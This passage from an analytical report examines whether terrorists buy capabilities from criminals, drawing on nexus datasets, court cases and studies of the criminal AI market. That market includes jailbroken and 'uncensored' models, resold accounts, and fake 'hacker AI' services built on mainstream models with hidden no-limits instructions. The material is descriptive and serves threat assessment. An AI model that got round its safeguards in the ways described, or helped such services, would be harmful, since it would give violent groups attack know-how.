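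The cautious version is better because this design could hardly have detected criminals shunning terrorists. Everyone in the sample was within two steps of one of 40 major smugglers, so a terrorist whom all criminals avoided could be included only by knowing another terrorist who dealt with one of the 40. Terrorists made up just 18 per cent of the sample, so if people had formed ties without regard to each other's activities, well over half of the terrorists' ties would have led to non-terrorists. The actual figure of 46 per cent is therefore not high for this sample. It does not prove shunning either, since members of any organisation mostly know each other, and it is not an estimate for terrorists in general.

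The labels add errors in both directions. Nearly half of the sample were only "suspicious individuals", and some of the terrorists' outside ties led to them. If governments later designated those people as terrorists, the 46 per cent would shrink. But governments also often label anyone who gives a group material support a terrorist, and World-Check generally followed the official label. A professional forger who sold passports to al-Qaida could therefore appear as a terrorist, and the sale would not count as a tie between a terrorist and a criminal.

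Most of the information about ties came from legal documents such as indictments and sanctions listings. A single transaction can be enough for the authorities to name two people as associates, although Helfstein and Solomon think repeated dealings are more likely to attract attention. The data don't show what either person knew, so a criminal who sold a car to a stranger could look the same as one who knowingly armed a bomber. This makes the data a poor test of whether sellers avoid customers they know to be terrorists. Members of organised crime groups averaged about three ties each, compared with nearly six for drug traffickers and nearly five for terrorists. Helfstein and Solomon infer that organised crime is fairly disciplined about limiting its contacts.

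Helfstein and Solomon also found that ties were most common in rich countries with capable police and in poor countries with many international disputes, whose governments may sponsor both militants and criminals. They disputed the common explanation that terrorists and criminals come together in failed or poor states because no police interfere. They saw little reason for either to need the other in a failed state, where terrorists can smuggle and rob without help and criminals can frighten people without hiring terrorists. In a rich country with capable police, making money illegally and attacking the state are both difficult, so each side gains by leaving one of these jobs to the other.

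Phillips and Schiele found that groups based in richer countries were more likely to cooperate with organised crime, but only when the model took other factors into account. Groups with a state sponsor also cooperated more. The researchers had expected the opposite, on the theory that terrorists turned to crime when governments stopped paying them.

Competent police in Paris or Berlin therefore do not cut a local cell off from criminal sellers.

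### Recruits who bring their skills with them

Kupatadze and Argomaniz, in *Understanding and Conceptualising European jihadists*, divide research on ties between terrorists and criminals into two strands. In the older one, researchers look for alliances between organisations. In the newer one, they study the neighbourhoods, prisons, gyms and cafés where criminals and extremists meet as individuals, and where terrorist groups and gangs recruit from the same pool of people. Kupatadze and Argomaniz think the newer strand explains recent European cases better.

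In the best-known study of that kind, *Criminal Pasts, Terrorist Futures*, Basra, Neumann and Brunner (2016) collected the life histories of 79 jihadists from Belgium, Britain, Denmark, France, Germany and the Netherlands who had been active since 2011 and had committed crimes before becoming extremists. At least 45, or 57 per cent, had been in prison before they radicalised. Fourteen of the 45 radicalised in prison, and eight of those 14 later took part in plots at home.

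Because Basra and colleagues selected only people with criminal pasts, their 57 per cent is not an estimate of how many jihadists in general have been in prison. Other studies have measured how common criminal pasts are. In *The Input*, Rekawek, Szucs and colleagues found that 95 of 310 European jihadists (31 per cent) had been arrested before 2015. Kupatadze and Argomaniz collect several more figures: about a third of foreign fighters in a Spanish study, 47 per cent of 140 Dutch fighters, and around two-thirds of 778 German ones. The results depend heavily on what counts as a criminal past. In an earlier German sample that Basra and colleagues cite, two-thirds of the fighters had police records but only one-third had convictions. Mullins and Wither, who look at terrorists more broadly, think that most have no criminal record and that the offences of those with one are often petty and non-violent.

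Basra and colleagues found evidence that former criminals brought to terrorism easier access to weapons, practice at staying unnoticed, and familiarity with violence. Nearly 30 per cent of the 79 people studied had experience with firearms, and half of those later became involved in plots at home. These men had learned their skills through crime before they joined, and the group had neither trained nor hired them.

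Recruiting someone who already has a skill differs from both building and buying in the usual sense. It brings the skill inside the group, as building does, but without the months of practice that make building slow and conspicuous. The group also avoids paying a stranger who might cheat it, although a recruit can still turn out to be an informer. In threat modeling, a test with untrained volunteers can therefore underestimate even a group that never buys anything, because one member may already have the skill the volunteers lack.

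Recruiting criminals can also make it easier for a terrorist group to buy weapons. "Access to weapons" depends partly on knowing people who sell them, and a recruit who has dealt with a supplier for years has some idea whether that supplier delivers and keeps quiet. Kupatadze and Argomaniz suggest that long acquaintance in shared surroundings can solve the problem of trust, and that deals between individuals or small groups carry less risk of exposure than deals between organisations. Similarly, a former fraudster could bring a cell a working account with a criminal AI service.

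But groups can recruit only the skills that exist around them. Of the 79, 68 per cent had committed petty crimes and 65 per cent violent ones, while only 6 per cent had a record of credit card fraud or identity theft. Basra and colleagues warn that the last figure is probably too low because data on such crimes are hard to get. Even so, the sample contains many people who could find a pistol and very few who had worked with anything more technical. A group that wanted a microbiologist would have to recruit outside the prisons and suburbs where these men met.

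It also isn't clear that groups planned to recruit criminals. Basra and colleagues found anecdotes of recruiters adapting their message to criminals, but could not establish that jihadist groups sought them out as a strategy. Mullins and Wither see little evidence that terrorists prefer ex-convicts, and point out that a person unknown to the police may be more useful to them. The simpler explanation is that groups recruited whoever was nearby and gained their skills incidentally. If so, the criminal skills available to a group depend on where its movement attracts followers, and the group cannot easily obtain a particular skill when it needs one.

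### Is the nexus one thing?

In *Rethinking Intersections of Crime and Terrorism*, Omelicheva and Markowitz (2021) collect several objections to the concept of ties between terrorists and criminals. "Terrorism" and "organised crime" each cover very different actors, including insurgents who control territory, transnational networks and local gangs. Researchers often treat contact between two individuals as proof that their organisations cooperate. Critics have also accused the field of confirmation bias, in which researchers looking for cooperation notice the cases where it happened. Omelicheva and Markowitz add that violent groups and criminals often compete, and that scholars have exaggerated how common and easy partnerships are by overlooking much of what keeps the two apart.

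These objections apply more strongly to some of the studies than to others. Phillips and Schiele count only organisations, so they do not mistake personal contacts for alliances. They also found no known cooperation for most groups, a result that a search biased towards finding ties would be unlikely to produce. However, they list large insurgent armies alongside tiny factions. Helfstein and Solomon count individuals, so a terrorist whose cousin sells drugs could add a tie without any transfer of goods or knowledge. Kupatadze and Argomaniz similarly point out that two groups that use the same illegal market may have no connection to each other.

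Omelicheva and Markowitz also object that the literature often treats the state as merely absent, when officials may take part in the drug trade or protect one group against another. Where they do, a violent group's access to criminal services may depend more on a local official than on the seller. Officials' involvement matters less for a subscription website than for a smuggling route, because the website's operator can work from a different country than the customer.

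### What the data would miss

Researchers can code only what the police, courts or journalists have found. According to GLOBSEC's *(Few) Jihadis without Jihad?* (2019), which describes the project behind the study of 310 jihadists, the original sample was 326 people whom European authorities had arrested or expelled in 2015, or who had died carrying out attacks that year. The sample therefore omits anyone who avoided attention in 2015.

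This kind of selection can make the observed share of plots involving criminal suppliers too high or too low. Suppose that 20 of 100 plots use a criminal supplier. If suppliers talk to the police, the authorities might detect half of those 20 plots but only a quarter of the other 80. They would know of 30 plots, and 10 of them, or a third, would involve a supplier, although the true share is a fifth. Now suppose that the authorities detect a quarter of all plots, but investigators notice only one in five purchases because the purchases are anonymous. They would know of 25 plots and see a supplier in just one, or 4 per cent. The first case resembles buying a gun from a gang already under surveillance, while the second is closer to paying for an AI service online.

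A cell that rented a jailbroken model for a month could easily leave no trace in the three best-known datasets.

| Study | What the researchers needed to find | Whether the rental would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips and Schiele | Published evidence of sustained cooperation between a terrorist group and organised crime | Probably not, because it was brief and the seller may not belong to any organised group |
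| Helfstein and Solomon | A recorded tie leading back to a major smuggler within two steps | Only if the authorities identified both buyer and seller and one of them already had such a tie |
| Basra and colleagues | A person's criminal past and later jihadist activity | No, although a buyer with earlier convictions might appear for other reasons |

The data are also old. The records behind the one-in-eight figure end in 2005, and even the newest of the three datasets dates from 2016, years before anyone could pay for access to an AI chatbot.

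Technical skill is the hardest thing to find in these studies. Makarenko listed expert knowledge as one reason for an alliance, but Phillips and Schiele recorded no reasons, and World-Check's labels describe a person's main illegal activity, not what one person taught another. The published table of the 79 jihadists has columns for firearms, violence, petty crime, trafficking and white-collar crime, but none for computing, even though it includes Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who joined Islamic State. Nobody can therefore use these numbers to compare how often groups obtained weapons with how often they obtained know-how. Phillips and Schiele call for finer data, including on the individual brokers who connect terrorists and criminals.

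## Case records of what violent groups have bought from criminals

Court files on single purchases contain details that the datasets lack, such as the price, what the buyer and seller told each other, and how much the buyer still had to do alone. Most of these files concern deals that ended in an attack or an arrest, so they can't be used to estimate how often violent groups buy from criminals. They are better evidence on whether sellers know who their customers are. In the gun and document cases, most sellers seem not to have known, and some deliberately avoided asking.

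### Firearms

The fullest record concerns the pistol an 18-year-old used to kill nine people at a Munich shopping centre in July 2016, an attack that Bavarian police later classed as right-wing violence. He found it on the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with anonymising software. The seller was an unemployed gun collector who called himself "rico", according to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's case summary, *LG München I, Urteil vom 19.01.2018, 12 KLs 111 Js 239798/16*. He had paid another forum user €1,600 for the Glock in the Czech Republic, and he sold it for €4,000 with about 200 rounds of ammunition.

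The two agreed the price in encrypted messages but met in person at a bus terminal in Marburg, where the buyer said he had moved to a dangerous neighbourhood and wanted to defend himself. Ten days later, while buying more ammunition for €350, he remarked that he might "shoot some foreigners" with it. The seller repeatedly warned him not to fool around like that, the buyer said it was a joke, and the sale went ahead.

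Prosecutors said the seller shared the gunman's far-right views and knew of his plans, according to AFP's *Seven years jail for man who sold gun to Munich mass killer*. The court instead found that he had neither known of the plan nor expected it, and sentenced him to seven years for negligent homicide and weapons offences. Germany's highest criminal court rejected appeals from the victims' relatives, who wanted him convicted as an accessory to murder, and from the seller, who wanted an acquittal. The judges held that the gunman had involved nobody in his planning, but that anyone selling a pistol in such dubious circumstances should have seen the danger of a killing, according to criminal-law-germany.lawyer's *Negligent homicide by selling guns in Darknet*. The seller was the first illegal arms dealer to be punished for an act in which he took no part, according to DW's *Munich shooting*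 (2018). Another court sentenced the operator of the platform to six years, according to DW's *Darknet operator sentenced to six years* (2018).

The seller said he collapsed when he learned what his customer had done, but he went on selling guns. This seems to contradict the idea that self-interest makes criminals avoid violent customers, though he may have been a poor judge of risk. Another dark-web user was arrested five days after the shooting. With that user's consent, customs investigators took over his account and used it to order a rifle and a pistol for €8,000 from the seller, known as "rico". They arrested "rico" at the same bus terminal in August. He gave them the pseudonyms of all his suppliers and customers, which led to four more investigations. If a cell still preparing an attack had bought from him, its pseudonym would have been among them.

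A pistol is a nearly complete capability. The gunman still had to pick a target and learn to shoot, but he needed nothing more from anyone else.

Only poor evidence links the dark web to the attacks of November 13, 2015, in which Islamic State gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, though the attacks are often cited as a second dark-web case. Later that month the German newspaper Bild claimed that a German dealer had sold four of the rifles used in the attacks to an "Arab in France", according to DW's *Paris attack weapons from Germany?* When prosecutors in Stuttgart brought charges over the sale, they said the main suspect had sent four rifles to a Paris address that did not exist. According to the news report *Germany: 3 charged for illegally making, selling firearms*, it was unclear whether the guns had ever left Germany, and prosecutors stressed that nothing indicated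 the attackers had used them.

Other guns reached or nearly reached Paris through couriers and acquaintances. Amedy Coulibaly, who murdered a policewoman and four hostages at a kosher supermarket in January 2015, had weapons that a Slovak company had sold as deactivated and someone later restored. A Paris court convicted his alleged helpers in 2020 but dropped the terrorist element for six of them and treated them as ordinary criminals. A week before the November attacks, German police stopped a Montenegrin driver heading for Paris with eight Kalashnikovs, pistols, grenades and explosives in his car. He admitted smuggling but denied knowing what the weapons were for, according to DW's *Montenegrin admits smuggling arms to Paris ahead of November attacks* (2016). iNFOnews' *Man arrested before Paris attacks admits smuggling weapons* reported that prosecutors argued he must have known from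 the type and number of weapons, but the court saw too little evidence of that.

Rajan Basra, who led the study of 79 jihadists with criminal pasts, said in an interview for Global Risk Insights' *Europe's crime-terror nexus* that lasting alliances are rare and single transactions more common. He said it is "not entirely clear" whether the arms traffickers in recent European cases knew they were dealing with terrorists. The buyers looked like regular customers, and in some cases they probably were, since UNODC (2019) notes that some of the November attackers may themselves have been active in criminal networks.

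People without such contacts can find it hard to buy at all. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) describes two men who planned to shoot police officers in Stockholm. One had joined Islamic State Khorasan Province, the group's Afghan branch, which had assigned him to carry out an attack in Europe. In September 2023 they travelled to the Czech Republic to buy guns but failed to get any. Europol does not explain why. The Flemish Peace Institute, which published a European study of terrorists' access to guns, says terrorists usually get them through criminal connections.

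Firearms are the item that violent groups most obviously want from criminals, but some get them in other ways. ICCT (2024), a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, collected 118 cases of right-wing extremists in Europe acquiring firearms between 2019 and 2024. Some bought guns illegally, while others owned them lawfully, stole them from soldiers and police, or made them, sometimes with 3D printers.

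### Forged papers and stolen data

Farid Kharkhach brokered false Belgian identity cards that went to the cell behind the November 2015 attacks. His customer, Khalid El Bakraoui, had a record for violent robbery, and Kharkhach told the court he had thought El Bakraoui was an ordinary criminal who wanted the cards for fraud. The judges largely believed him. Of the 20 defendants they convicted in June 2022, he was the only one they cleared of a terrorist offence, and they sentenced him to two years in prison.

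El Bakraoui's criminal record made the story plausible and would have made the purchase easier, since a former robber asking for false papers is unremarkable in that trade. The cell used such cards to rent hideouts and send money, so the papers helped its members stay hidden while they did everything else themselves.

Stolen data can pass between people who have never met. In 2015 Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo, broke into servers in the United States and copied the personal details of about 1,300 American military and government staff. *Beneath the Surface* (2024), a study by the United Nations crime and counter-terrorism bodies UNICRI and UNOCT, recounts that he contacted members of Islamic State through Twitter and Skype and gave them the details, which the group's hacking division then published. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

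The Ferizi case, which comes up in almost every discussion of terrorists and cybercriminals, was hardly a market transaction. Ferizi approached Islamic State himself, knew whom he was dealing with, and pleaded guilty to supporting the group. No public evidence suggests that it paid him. He is better described as a volunteer with a useful skill, much like Junaid Hussain, the British hacker to whom he gave the files. Publishing the list took no skill and was frightening in itself, but anyone who wanted to kill a person named on it would have had to find and attack them without further help from Ferizi.

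### Radioactive material, with police as the buyers

In the best-known cases of nuclear smuggling, real sellers dealt with government agents posing as buyers. In August 1994, police at Munich airport seized more than 350 grams of plutonium from a Moscow flight. The buyers were undercover agents, and the German parliament later investigated whether the authorities had created the demand themselves. In 2006, a Russian trader, Oleg Khintsagov, carried highly enriched uranium into Georgia for a buyer who turned out to be a Georgian officer.

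In 2015, Desmond Butler and Vadim Ghirda of the Associated Press investigated four sting operations in Moldova. In the 2011 case, the middleman wanted an Islamist buyer because he hoped the uranium would be used to attack Americans. In a case from early 2015, a smuggler offered caesium to a man he believed to represent Islamic State. Stings catch only people who are willing to sell, so these cases can't show how many others would have refused.

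Real terrorist buyers appear much less often. Jamal al-Fadl, an al-Qaida defector, testified in New York in 2001 that the group had tried to buy uranium in Sudan for $1.5 million in the early 1990s. He said he had seen a metal cylinder with writing on it, but he did not know what it contained or whether the purchase went through.

A group in al-Qaida's position has to assume that the seller is either a swindler or a policeman, and it needs a laboratory to rule out a swindle. In the terms of the make-or-buy comparison, q is very low and d is very high. The seized amounts were also well short of what a nuclear weapon requires, so even after an honest deal the buyer would still have needed more material and people able to turn it into a weapon. The stings catch some sellers, and each sting reported in the newspapers also makes the remaining sellers less credible.

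### Aum Shinrikyo bought equipment and kept the work inside

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and used it mainly to build its own weapons. Its members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, killing 13. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, drew on interviews with imprisoned members to reconstruct how the movement had acquired its weapons.

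Aum bought large quantities of chemicals and laboratory equipment, mostly from legitimate companies and through firms it had set up for the purpose. The suppliers had no particular reason to suspect a company placing a large order. In Russia, where the group had thousands of followers, it acquired a military helicopter, looked for weapons and cultivated contacts with scientists and officials. One senior member's notebooks contained a query about the price of a nuclear warhead, but he does not seem to have found a seller.

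Aum's members did the weapons work themselves. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a postgraduate degree in organic chemistry, developed the sarin. Seiichi Endo, who had left a research career in biology, ran a biological programme that lasted for years but never produced a weapon that harmed anyone as intended. Aum also planned to make a thousand assault rifles based on a Russian model, but completed hardly any.

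Danzig and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the members' lack of tacit knowledge and to the movement's secrecy. The leadership gave sensitive jobs to people it trusted, whether or not they were the most capable, and few others could check their work. Aum could have afforded better specialists, but telling them what the work was for would have put the whole movement at risk. Williamson's theory predicts this problem with relationship-specific skill.

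The case bears on AI because Endo could have consulted a model instead of other members or outsiders whose consciences might have stopped them from helping. That might not have been enough, because several of his difficulties lay in practical work that he did not know he was doing badly.

### When the customer is a state

Governments have recently hired criminals for violence with some success, which might suggest that anyone with enough money could do the same. In March 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Foxtrot, a Swedish criminal network, accusing it of attacking the Israeli embassy in Stockholm on Iran's behalf. Europol sees indications that Iranian actors and their proxies, working partly through criminal networks, were behind a series of incidents in several EU countries in 2026.

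Some of the work is split into small tasks that look harmless. German prosecutors allege that three men posted two parcels containing GPS trackers from Cologne to Ukraine in March 2025, on instructions from a Russian intelligence service passed through intermediaries in Mariupol. The trackers were meant to reveal a delivery company's routes so that later parcels could carry incendiary devices, according to Ukrinform's *German prosecutors charge two Ukrainians with espionage*. The men were individual recruits rather than an established gang. Europol notes that such proxies may not know the strategic aim and that their employers can treat them as expendable.

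The market for hired violence also has purely criminal customers. Europol's *The Blueprint of Criminal Opportunism*, a 2026 study of the EU's 731 most threatening criminal networks, describes two 18-year-olds in Sweden whom police suspect of recruiting youngsters for killings and helping to supply them with weapons and safe houses. A violent group could in principle hire a teenager through recruiters like these, and the teenager would not need to know anything about the group's ideology.

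Unlike a four-person cell, however, a state can protect a hacker from extradition or threaten him with prison if he refuses to cooperate. Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime gives money and refuge as reasons why criminals cooperate with states, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol Warns of “Shadow Alliance” Between States and Criminals* (2025). States in turn get deniability and the use of infrastructure that others have already built. Europol also found that cybercriminals may serve a state under coercion, in return for protection, or without realising it.

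The consequences of exposure differ even more between states and cells. If police arrest a gang that works for Iran, Iran may face sanctions and lose some diplomats, but its intelligence service will keep operating. A cell that hires an informer will be destroyed. In the make-or-buy comparison, a state can tolerate a high d because its L is small. It can also try again, and by placing orders year after year it builds a reputation for paying that a cell planning one attack cannot build.

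The growth of state outsourcing is weak evidence that ordinary terrorists can hire the same people. It is stronger evidence for government-backed groups, because a government can lend them its contacts and credibility.

### The forecast that terrorists would buy cyberattacks

Cybercrime is the nearest precedent for a market in AI capability. By the mid-2010s, someone with no technical skill could rent software and infrastructure for an attack. Europol's *IOCATA 2016* (2016), an annual assessment of internet crime, warned that anyone, including "non-technically skilled terrorists", could use criminal services to carry out attacks out of proportion to their own ability. It also said terrorists might start using ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to finance physical attacks.

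Police forces reported far more modest activity, with terrorists mostly using the internet for propaganda, recruitment and communication. The most common attack was defacement, in which hackers replace a website's content with their own, usually by exploiting well-known weaknesses. Europol found little evidence of sophisticated attacks. Police reported no significant trend towards terrorist use of the dark web, although some investigations suggested that terrorists knew what they could buy there.

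Eight years later UNICRI and UNOCT went further and called cybercrime-as-a-service "a paradigm shift in terms of cyber-enabled terrorism". They argued that a group that can buy the skills for advanced attacks does not need to have them, whereas many experts had considered the threat of such attacks low because terrorists lacked the skills. Their criticism is correct, and it applies equally to AI threat models based only on the attacker's own abilities. Showing that terrorists actually buy these skills requires different evidence.

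The researchers searched open sources, collected material from the dark web and encrypted channels, consulted police forces and security companies, and sent a survey to counter-terrorism and law enforcement agencies. They describe the study as exploratory and its findings as indicative. They say their analysis would have been more thorough if they had had access to devices seized in earlier police investigations and tools for tracing cryptocurrency payments. Those devices and tools are the sources most likely to reveal a customer's identity.

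Attribution became the main obstacle to documenting what violent groups have bought from criminals. When a hospital's computers fail, investigators may be able to identify the malicious software without learning who paid for it. Even when the culprit is known, the motive can be unclear, because the same hacker may steal for money at one time and for a cause at another. UNICRI and UNOCT add that some attacks that look financial could have a hidden political purpose. Attacks that look political could also have a hidden financial purpose, but neither possibility counts as evidence until someone finds a case.

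Because there were few terrorist cases to study, they also looked at a broader group. Much of their analysis concerns people "motivated more by a belief system than purely by financial considerations", mainly hacktivists, who hack for political, religious or social causes. They infer what would be plausible for terrorists from the behaviour of groups such as Anonymous, Killnet and GhostSec. The table shows the evidence this gave them for the main services they examined.

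| Service | Use by hacktivists and others with a cause | Named link to a terrorist group |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic | Well documented, and the clearest example of all | LizardSquad, which claimed to support Islamic State, created its own tool |
| Stolen data | Several groups steal data, then sell it or give it away | Ferizi gave Islamic State the data he had stolen |
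| Access to companies' networks | Too little information to establish how much they buy | None |
| Ransomware | Limited evidence; GhostSec offered its own product for $999 in a trial phase | None, only a warning from the G7 countries that ransoms could finance terrorism |

In both of the named links, the person or group with the terrorist connection was the supplier. GhostSec is also a seller. UNICRI and UNOCT cite reports of terrorists buying on dark-web markets, but the purchases were guns, stolen credit cards and passports. Their two gun cases are Munich and Paris, and the Stuttgart prosecutors had found no indication to support the Paris allegation. UNICRI and UNOCT acknowledge that they could not establish what most of these dealings involved or connect them to cyberattacks.

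Hacktivists are also a questionable proxy for terrorists. They tend to have some technical skill, they advertise their attacks, and many would never kill anyone. Killnet, which had claimed attacks on critical infrastructure, promised in 2023 to follow the Red Cross's rules for civilian hackers. Taking a ministry's website offline for an afternoon is much more useful to a movement that wants attention than to a group whose method is killing people. The hacktivist evidence does establish that criminal sellers serve customers with political motives and don't seem to object to those motives.

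UNICRI and UNOCT rightly argue that a lack of information does not rule out connections between terrorist groups and cybercriminals. They also call it reasonable to assume that terrorist groups are likely to be active in the cybercrime underground, and that rented services are or could become a key enabler of their attacks. The evidence supports only the claim that these services could become a key enabler.

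### Why the purchases did not follow

By 2026, ten years after the first forecast, the position had barely changed. Europol reports that structural relationships between criminal networks and terrorists "did not appear widespread", although the two occasionally interacted, in some cases over weapons, drugs or money laundering. It still describes a risk of "the use of crime-as-a-service for terrorism-related offences", created by the overlap in recruits, methods and tools. Europol's study of the most threatening criminal networks found that about 5 per cent had a link to terrorism, mainly of the ethno-nationalist kind. A single member's expression of support can count as a link, so the share that has sold anything to terrorists must be smaller.

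EU countries reported 45 completed, failed or foiled terrorist attacks in 2025. Europol gives the method for 41 of them, and none was a cyberattack. Fifteen were stabbings and 11 were bombings; the rest were arson, shootings, property damage and one attack with a car.

Poor detection could explain why so few purchases have come to light, since an investigator who catches a man with a knife has little reason to look for a hacking subscription that he never used. It cannot easily explain why no successful attacks using them have come to light, because terrorists want the public to know about their attacks. A group that had shut down a power station with rented software would have claimed it. The purchases that investigators have missed were probably small, fraudulent or unsuccessful.

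Purchases by violent groups could be found in the customer records that police often get when they seize a criminal service. According to Europol, one international operation targeted more than 75,000 users of services that flood websites with traffic, and the closure of a VPN service popular with criminals exposed thousands more. Europol links the VPN's users to ransomware, fraud and other serious crime, but does not say whether anyone compared either list with the names of terrorism suspects. A careful comparison that found no matches would be much better evidence that violent groups rarely use these services than ten years without reported cases.

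Fear of exposure must deter some buyers. The Munich seller's arrest, the nuclear stings and the supposed cartel assassin who worked for American drug agents all give violent groups reason to distrust strangers. Yet terrorists keep trying to buy guns, even though the buyer often has to turn up in person. In October 2025, German police arrested three suspected Hamas members on suspicion of procuring firearms and ammunition. Renting a hacking tool from home is safer than meeting a gun seller, so if fear were the main explanation, violent groups should buy hacking tools more often than guns.

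Building a weapon is not obviously safer than buying one. In September 2025, Belgian authorities caught two young Islamic State sympathisers trying to make explosives, because their internet searches had exposed them.

Low demand is the remaining explanation, and it fits the record best. Most attackers in Europe act alone or in small cells and choose weapons they already know how to use. Eight of the nine completed jihadist attacks in 2025 were stabbings. UNICRI and UNOCT themselves mention the common view that a cyberattack lacks the spectacle of physical violence. Even a customer who rents an attack must choose a target, understand the product and make sure the result looks like terrorism rather than a technical fault, and many militants may not want such an attack in the first place.

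However, demand partly depends on supply. Europol says that jihadists continued to discuss complex methods in 2025, but that a lack of operational experience or adequate contacts limited their ambitions. Some attackers may have settled for knives after trying to get something else, like the two men who went to the Czech Republic, or because they didn't know whom to ask. If the market were easier to use, this hidden demand might become visible.

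Violent groups could start buying AI services sooner than they did cyberattack services. Renting a cyberattack means adopting a new kind of attack that few groups have shown much interest in, whereas a rented AI model could advise on the explosives and firearms they already want. Some groups may not need a seller, though. Europol notes that extremists already use AI to research attacks, and that users looking to get around safeguards share jailbreaking methods.

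## Measurements of the criminal market for AI services

A violent group looking for a seller would find four kinds of product: jailbroken access to commercial models, stolen or resold accounts, modified open models, and finished services in which the customer never uses a model directly. For example, someone who wants to open a bank account under a false name can buy a package that includes the fake selfie video the bank requires, without knowing which AI system made it.

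A customer who buys a stolen account still has to get past the developer's safeguards. A finished service requires the least from the customer, but it does only one job, such as fooling a bank's identity check. Someone planning an attack would get more from access to a model.

Buyers often cannot tell which of these they are paying for. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a security company's overview of the market, treats most brand names as labels that sellers drop after a takedown or a failure. Several unrelated services may also share one well-known name.

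### Counting what is for sale

The best-known count dates from the market's first year and mostly concerns models that are now obsolete. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched nine underground marketplaces and forums using 145 keywords related to language models. They collected 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023, filtered them with an AI model and checked the results by hand. Only 25 of the listings advertised malicious AI services. These covered 14 services, and a single seller had posted 11 of the 25 listings.

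The researchers also found 198 free chatbots that users had built on two mainstream chatbot-sharing sites and that would write malware, phishing emails or scam websites. These free chatbots outnumbered paid services by 14 to one.

Counting advertisements overestimates the supply of AI services, because listings stay up after the services stop working. Of the 25 listings, 24 were still up in March 2024, but only four of the nine services that the researchers had managed to obtain still worked. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the old models they depended on, and two because the sites hosting them had gone down.

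A second study by some of the same researchers, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), sought to count the "uncensored" models uploaded to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. Because testing hundreds of thousands of models one by one was impractical, the researchers mapped which models derived from which others and what data their makers had used. They then trained software to identify uncensored models in the map from their connections to 1,218 already known to be uncensored. It flagged 11,598 of the 17,104 models in the map. The researchers tested 84 of the flagged models at random and all were uncensored, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3.5 per cent.

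That total is less alarming than it looks because it includes compressed copies and mixtures of other models, as well as models that never had safeguards. One of the latter, an ordinary base model that developers build on, accounts for more than 19 million downloads, most of them presumably unrelated to crime. The total still shows that a person who wants a model that doesn't refuse can get one without paying.

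The same study looked for traces of these models on three underground forums. Of 16,106 listings, 32 were relevant, and they referred to 61 models. Twenty of the 32 promoted applications. Both studies found roughly one relevant listing in every 500 they collected. This ratio depends on the forums and keywords the researchers chose, so it does not measure AI's share of criminal trade, but it is evidence against a large supply of such products. Experienced forum users were also giving newcomers instructions and scripts for building substitutes for the paid services, which probably reduced sales.

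Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, examined what people write about AI on cybercrime forums. They collected 97,895 threads that contained AI-related words and began between November 2022 and December 2025 from a Cambridge University archive. They analysed 3,203 threads closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later added threads up to July 2026.

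Researchers studying criminal forums found periodic excitement about jailbroken models and many requests for free access, but very little discussion of whether the products were useful. None of the AI topics they tracked up to December 2025 exceeded 100 threads in a month. That is an undercount, because their sorting software failed to classify about 44 per cent of the threads on a set of boards known to be about AI. Those who did adopt AI mostly used ordinary commercial products, and the people who benefited were largely skilled already. Beginners had less use for AI because they could get ready-made scripts and learn from other people on the forums.

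Forum discussion is an imperfect measure of use, because a criminal with a tool that works has little reason to tell competitors about it. But sellers rely on customer recommendations, so if these services had thousands of satisfied customers, some recommendations should have appeared on the forums.

### What buyers receive

In 2023 Lin and colleagues tried to obtain the 14 services they had found. They received free trial copies of two and paid for seven others that worked. They paid for three more but never received access. Another seller became suspicious when they asked what the product could do, and refused to deal with them. A terrorist who asked the same questions might also have been refused, though the seller was worried about researchers rather than terrorists.

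Three failures in ten payments is a much lower fraud rate than the 80 per cent in Herley and Florêncio's example of stolen card numbers. But ten purchases is a very small sample, and what a service delivers may still be useless.

To test quality, the researchers took 31 malicious requests from the sellers' own advertisements and put each one to every service three times. They checked whether the resulting code compiled, emails were readable, web pages loaded, and standard security tools caught the output. Two services were good at producing malicious code that compiled and escaped detection, and another wrote convincing phishing emails. Most were poor at making scam websites. Code that compiles may still fail in a real attack, and the models are three years out of date, so these tests are better evidence of how much the services differed in quality than of what a buyer could get today.

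*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer leading commercial models at a discount, or in countries where the developers don't sell them. The researchers searched the published code behind academic papers and found that 21 of 92 projects that used commercial models had gone through at least one reseller. Following those links led them to 17 resellers used in 187 papers. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. Eleven used the same free reselling software or a version of it, which suggests that starting such a business takes little skill.

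The researchers then tested 24 model connections sold by three popular resellers. Each model has a recognisable style of wording, and 11 of the connections gave answers that did not match the model the customer was paying for. Another three looked doubtful. On a set of medical exam questions, one Google model scored about 84 per cent when the researchers bought access from Google and about 37 per cent through each of the three resellers. The resold models were sometimes more likely than the originals to produce harmful answers and sometimes less likely.

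These customers were scientists, and a reseller that serves criminals might behave better or worse. But the medical result shows how much quality buyers could lose without noticing if they can't check the answers.

Sellers of jailbroken or "unrestricted" models make false claims too. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho of the security company Trend Micro describe a service whose operator insisted that it ran its own uncensored model on its own machines. Their analysis indicated that the service passed customers' requests to one or more mainstream models, including Google's, and concealed where it sent them.

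Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) describes a case that became public on December 1. Analysts from the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of a service sold as AI for hackers. They found that it ran on an ordinary open-weight model from the French company Mistral, with hidden instructions to act as an AI without limits. The service advertised automatic network scanning and viruses that rewrite themselves, but the operators had made up both features. Customers instead received summaries of publicly available articles on cybersecurity.

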